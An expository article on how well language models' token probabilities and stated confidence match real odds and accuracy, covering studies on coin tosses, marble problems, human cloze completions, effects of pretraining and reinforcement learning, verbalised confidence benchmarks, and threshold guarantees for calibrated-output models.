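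They sent each version of a prompt only five times. This hardly matters for the coin, because a single reply gives the scores of all the likely next tokens for that wording. But five replies are too few to check whether answers come up as often as their scores imply, and one result suggests that they may not. DeepSeek's average score for rolling a 4 was 0.3, or 0.593 when the prompt included the word "fair", yet it answered 4 in all ten replies. If the replies had followed the scores, the chance of this would have been below 1 in 2,000, so the service may have altered the scores before sampling.

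The scores near 1 for "heads" accurately predicted the output, since both models wrote "heads" every time. They were wrong only as probabilities for a coin toss. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) ran a larger test, sending each prompt 200 times. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model gave 42 in 78% of its replies. When the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of them. Five other model families also favoured particular numbers, including 73 and 47. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found several newer models whose coin tosses were nearly even in one language and heavily lopsided in another.

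The models can usually describe the odds correctly. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which correctly named the type and parameters of at least 90% of the distributions in five common families. But for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, it gave "heads" a score of 0.678. Larger models in the study were no better, and the best fix that left the weights unchanged removed only 19% of the error.

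Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested language models on prompts that give the odds of each outcome. In one example, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to complete the colour. The probability of drawing red is 99/197, or 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. The researchers tested twelve instruction-tuned models on many such sentences about marbles, and on short stories in which, for instance, lightning strikes one of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. They measured the distance between the models' scores and the odds in the prompt, with zero for a perfect match.

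| Method | Marbles | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Always 70% on the more numerous option | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Probabilities chosen at random | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Best language model | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Always 100% on the more numerous option | 0.47 | 0.44 |

On the stories, no model beat the rule of putting all the probability on the more numerous option. Irrelevant details also affected the answers. When white was the second colour in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the first colour, whatever the numbers were. Instruction tuning helped by moving probability from irrelevant words to the two valid answers, whose combined share for the marbles rose from 0.38 to 0.80 in Llama-3.1-8B. But it also concentrated that probability on one of the two.

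Lovering and colleagues assume that the scores should follow the odds in the story. Training with log loss produces such scores only if writers' endings follow those odds. Writers who mention 99 cedars and 17 spruces might have lightning strike a cedar nearly every time, and then a score close to 1 for "cedar" would be the right probability for the next word. Nobody has counted such endings, so although the results show that these models simulate chance poorly, they do not show how well the scores match what writers do.

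### Comparison with people's completions

A more direct test of whether next-token probabilities match what people write uses sentences that many people have completed. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares human completions of 3,085 sentence beginnings, at least 100 for each, with the scores of Pythia, a family of base models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's most common answers were "hive", "swarm" and "bee", and the largest model's top two were "swarm" and "bee".

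The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the share of people who chose each word, and larger models generally fitted better. Words that 75% of people chose had an average score of only about 0.25. Jacobs and Grobol suspect miscalibration, but one other explanation is that the volunteers were probably finishing a sentence, whereas a writer can put an adjective before the noun. The 160-million-parameter model's third choice after "encountering a" was "new", which makes sense in running text but can't end the sentence.

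The other explanation is that the comparison grouped words by the share of people who chose them, while calibration concerns words with the same score. The classifier that gives all older patients 0.7 for pneumonia is calibrated, yet its score is too low for patients with a cough, 90% of whom have the disease. A calibrated but imprecise language model would likewise give the words people choose most often scores that are too low. The comparison therefore shows that Pythia often fails to single out the word most people choose, but it is weak evidence that the scores are miscalibrated.

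### Why pretraining favours calibration

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument that log loss should leave a base model calibrated in at least one sense. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Suppose they make up 30% of what the model would write but only 20% of real text. Now multiply the probabilities of all these texts by a factor s and rescale everything to sum to 1. The average log loss changes by

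ln(0.3s + 0.7) − 0.2 ln s

At s = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of this expression is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, the gap between the two shares, so a slightly smaller s lowers the loss. The best value is 0.58, which brings the model's share down to 20%. If a network can approximate such a simple adjustment, training should already have made it, and the gap should be close to zero. Błasiok and colleagues reason about classifiers in the same way.

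The condition is weak because it compares two shares at a single threshold, so a model that gave every text the same probability would meet it. But measurements on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token from A to D, support the wider claim. Kalai and colleagues reprint two histograms from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which show that before reinforcement learning the model's scores for its answers were close to the share that were correct, and that afterwards they were clearly off.

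A calibrated base model can still write falsehoods. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the best the model can do is give each date a score of about 1/365. These scores are calibrated, but a program that samples from them writes a wrong date about 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues prove a related bound for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a calibrated base model that never declines to answer is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

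Next-token probabilities can also become less accurate as a model generates a long text. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token after human-written text, but when it generates text, it predicts the next token after its own. This is a distribution shift. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured the effect in base models with up to 72 billion parameters. If a model's probabilities were right, the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to tokens would be the same for its own text as for human text. The two averages were close at the start of a text, but the average for the model's own text then rose with each token, so the text became less and less predictable.

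Larger models were hardly better at this. For Wikipedia articles and stories, the error shrank very slowly with scale, and Cao and colleagues estimate that cutting it to a tenth would take roughly ten billion times as much data. For computer code, the error shrank faster. Discarding unlikely tokens keeps a text coherent, but it raises the log loss on human writing because it rules out words that people use. Instruction tuning also raised the log loss, and it made the largest models too predictable.

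### What reinforcement learning rewards

Suppose that, for some kind of question, answer A is right in 70% of cases and B in the other 30%, and that nothing in the question shows which. Reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers A with probability p, the average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

If A is one of two possible answers and is right 70% of the time, a model that outputs A with probability p earns an average reward of 0.58 at p = 0.7 and 0.70 at p = 1, so training pushes p towards 1. The average reward equals 1 minus the expected absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. After such training, a score near 1 still matches how often the model outputs A, but A is right only 70% of the time.

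*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) draws the same contrast between matching frequencies in data and maximising reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B was trained with rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362, although its reasoning became more accurate.

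When a model writes out its reasoning first, the score of the final answer is even less informative. Suppose half of its attempts at a problem lead to 12 and half to 15. The reasoning already contains the answer by the time the model writes it, so the answer token's score is close to 1 in every attempt, even though the probability of answering 12 is only 0.5. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that these final scores varied very little even before reinforcement learning. Training that selects the best attempts cannot improve calibration if hardly any attempt has a moderate score.

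The benchmarks that developers optimise for also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and giving 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a loss of 9 points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are considerably more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

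Reinforcement learning can also train a model to match target frequencies if the reward is designed for that. Arabi and colleagues sampled groups of answers from their small model and rewarded each answer by twice the difference between its target probability and the fraction of the other answers that matched it. Suppose the coin should land heads with probability 0.005, and 43 of 64 answers are "heads". Each "heads" then gets a reward of 2 × (0.005 − 42/63) = −1.32, and each "tails" gets 2 × (0.995 − 20/63) = 1.36. After one to three hours of training on a graphics processor, the score for "heads" had fallen from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still about eight times the target.

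### Calibration over meanings

Multiple-choice questions are a special case, because a single token gives the answer. For open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues measure calibration over meanings. They draw 50 answers to the same question without altering the scores and group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Where simple text matching is not enough, another language model does the grouping. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 mean Paris, it is 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 from the sampling. The model is calibrated if, among all questions with a confidence of 0.7, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

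They ran more than 650 such experiments on models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, using trivia questions, other factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Base models that answered in a few words or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. Many post-trained models were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

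In one comparison of three related versions of the model Mistral-7B, the base version and a version further trained on example replies with log loss were fairly well calibrated. Adding direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one, made calibration much worse.

Written reasoning also worsened calibration in base models, but on school mathematics it made them underconfident. Their most frequent answer was almost always right, even when many of the 50 attempts gave other answers. Miscalibration is expected under Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, in which a network can correct its confidence during pretraining only if it can predict the distribution of its answers before writing the first token. It usually can't do this when the answer requires a long calculation. They tested this by training small additions to several models to predict that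 distribution directly from the question. The models whose additions predicted it least accurately were also the worst calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models, unlike those of image classifiers, watch the loss on new data and stop training before it rises. The good results for base models also depend on the questions resembling the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that on questions about popular misconceptions, where many writers are wrong, what people write will no longer be a reliable guide to what is true.

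Dixon adds a step for a case like the urgent patient. After adding the phrases' probabilities to get 0.60, one checks held-out cases to see how often patients with that total really are urgent, and the answer might be 0.51. In Dixon's experiments with two models, probabilities obtained from phrases did better than percentages the same models wrote in their replies.

### Confidence that a model writes down

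If a model replies "I am 90% sure", the percentage is generated text. The token "90" has its own score, the probability of writing "90", which may be unrelated to 0.9. Many commercial services do not reveal token scores, so researchers often have to ask the model for a percentage instead.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some of the questions were nearly unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% has an expected squared error of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, just ahead of a human volunteer at 0.105 who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser. Squared error also rewards knowing the answers, so a low value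 is not proof of good calibration, and Opus 4.6 was in fact underconfident on all four types of question.

Later models still tend to be overconfident. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), all eight models tested on MMMU-Pro, an exam with images, had an average confidence above their accuracy. The gap was 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated, and 59.6 for the worst. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers to straightforward questions with a stated confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on straightforward questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find.

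In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. They had the model choose 100 conjectures, each of which it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then spent up to three weeks on them. The researchers left out 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly posed. The model's probabilities for the other 87 added up to about 54, but it proved or refuted nine.

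| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 |

The probabilities were far too high but still useful for choosing what to work on. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time. Recalibration could in principle replace 0.825 with 0.375, but eight conjectures are too few to estimate that number reliably. The error is also inflated because the model selected problems for which its own estimate was high, and such estimates are more likely to be overestimates.

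### Models trained to report calibrated probabilities

In 2026, developers released models designed to output usable probabilities. Brom and Weigang audited two of them, Jev 1.13 and Laya. The user supplies a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and the model gives each answer a softmax score. The developers of both models made calibration a goal of training. Laya's reward, for example, consists of strictly proper scoring rules.

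The "confidence" that such a service reports may differ from the score. With two options and a top score of 0.9, Jev reports a confidence of 0.8, because it rescales the score so that pure guessing counts as zero. Laya reports 0.53 for the same scores, because its measure depends on how evenly the probability is spread. Only the 0.9 could be read as an estimate of how often the answers are right.

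Other researchers have checked that share. According to Brom and Weigang's literature survey, one study found Jev well calibrated on 37 datasets, while another found it systematically underconfident on artificial test cases. A third found one version of Laya underconfident throughout, which temperature scaling corrected.

Brom and Weigang tested a common use of these scores, in which software acts alone on every decision that scores above some threshold and passes the rest to a person. The operator wants a guarantee that, say, 95% of the automatic decisions are right. The obvious method is to pick a threshold above which 95% of held-out decisions were right. But if 95 of 100 such decisions were right, the true rate could easily be 92%, and trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely. This method fell short of the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, which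 accepts a threshold only after a statistical test that allows for chance, achieved it in all 190.

That safeguard assumes that the new cases come from the same population as the held-out ones. When Brom and Weigang chose Jev's threshold on English requests and applied it to 51 other languages and regional variants, the 95% guarantee held in only eight of them. A guarantee based on clean text also failed when the text contained ordinary typing errors.
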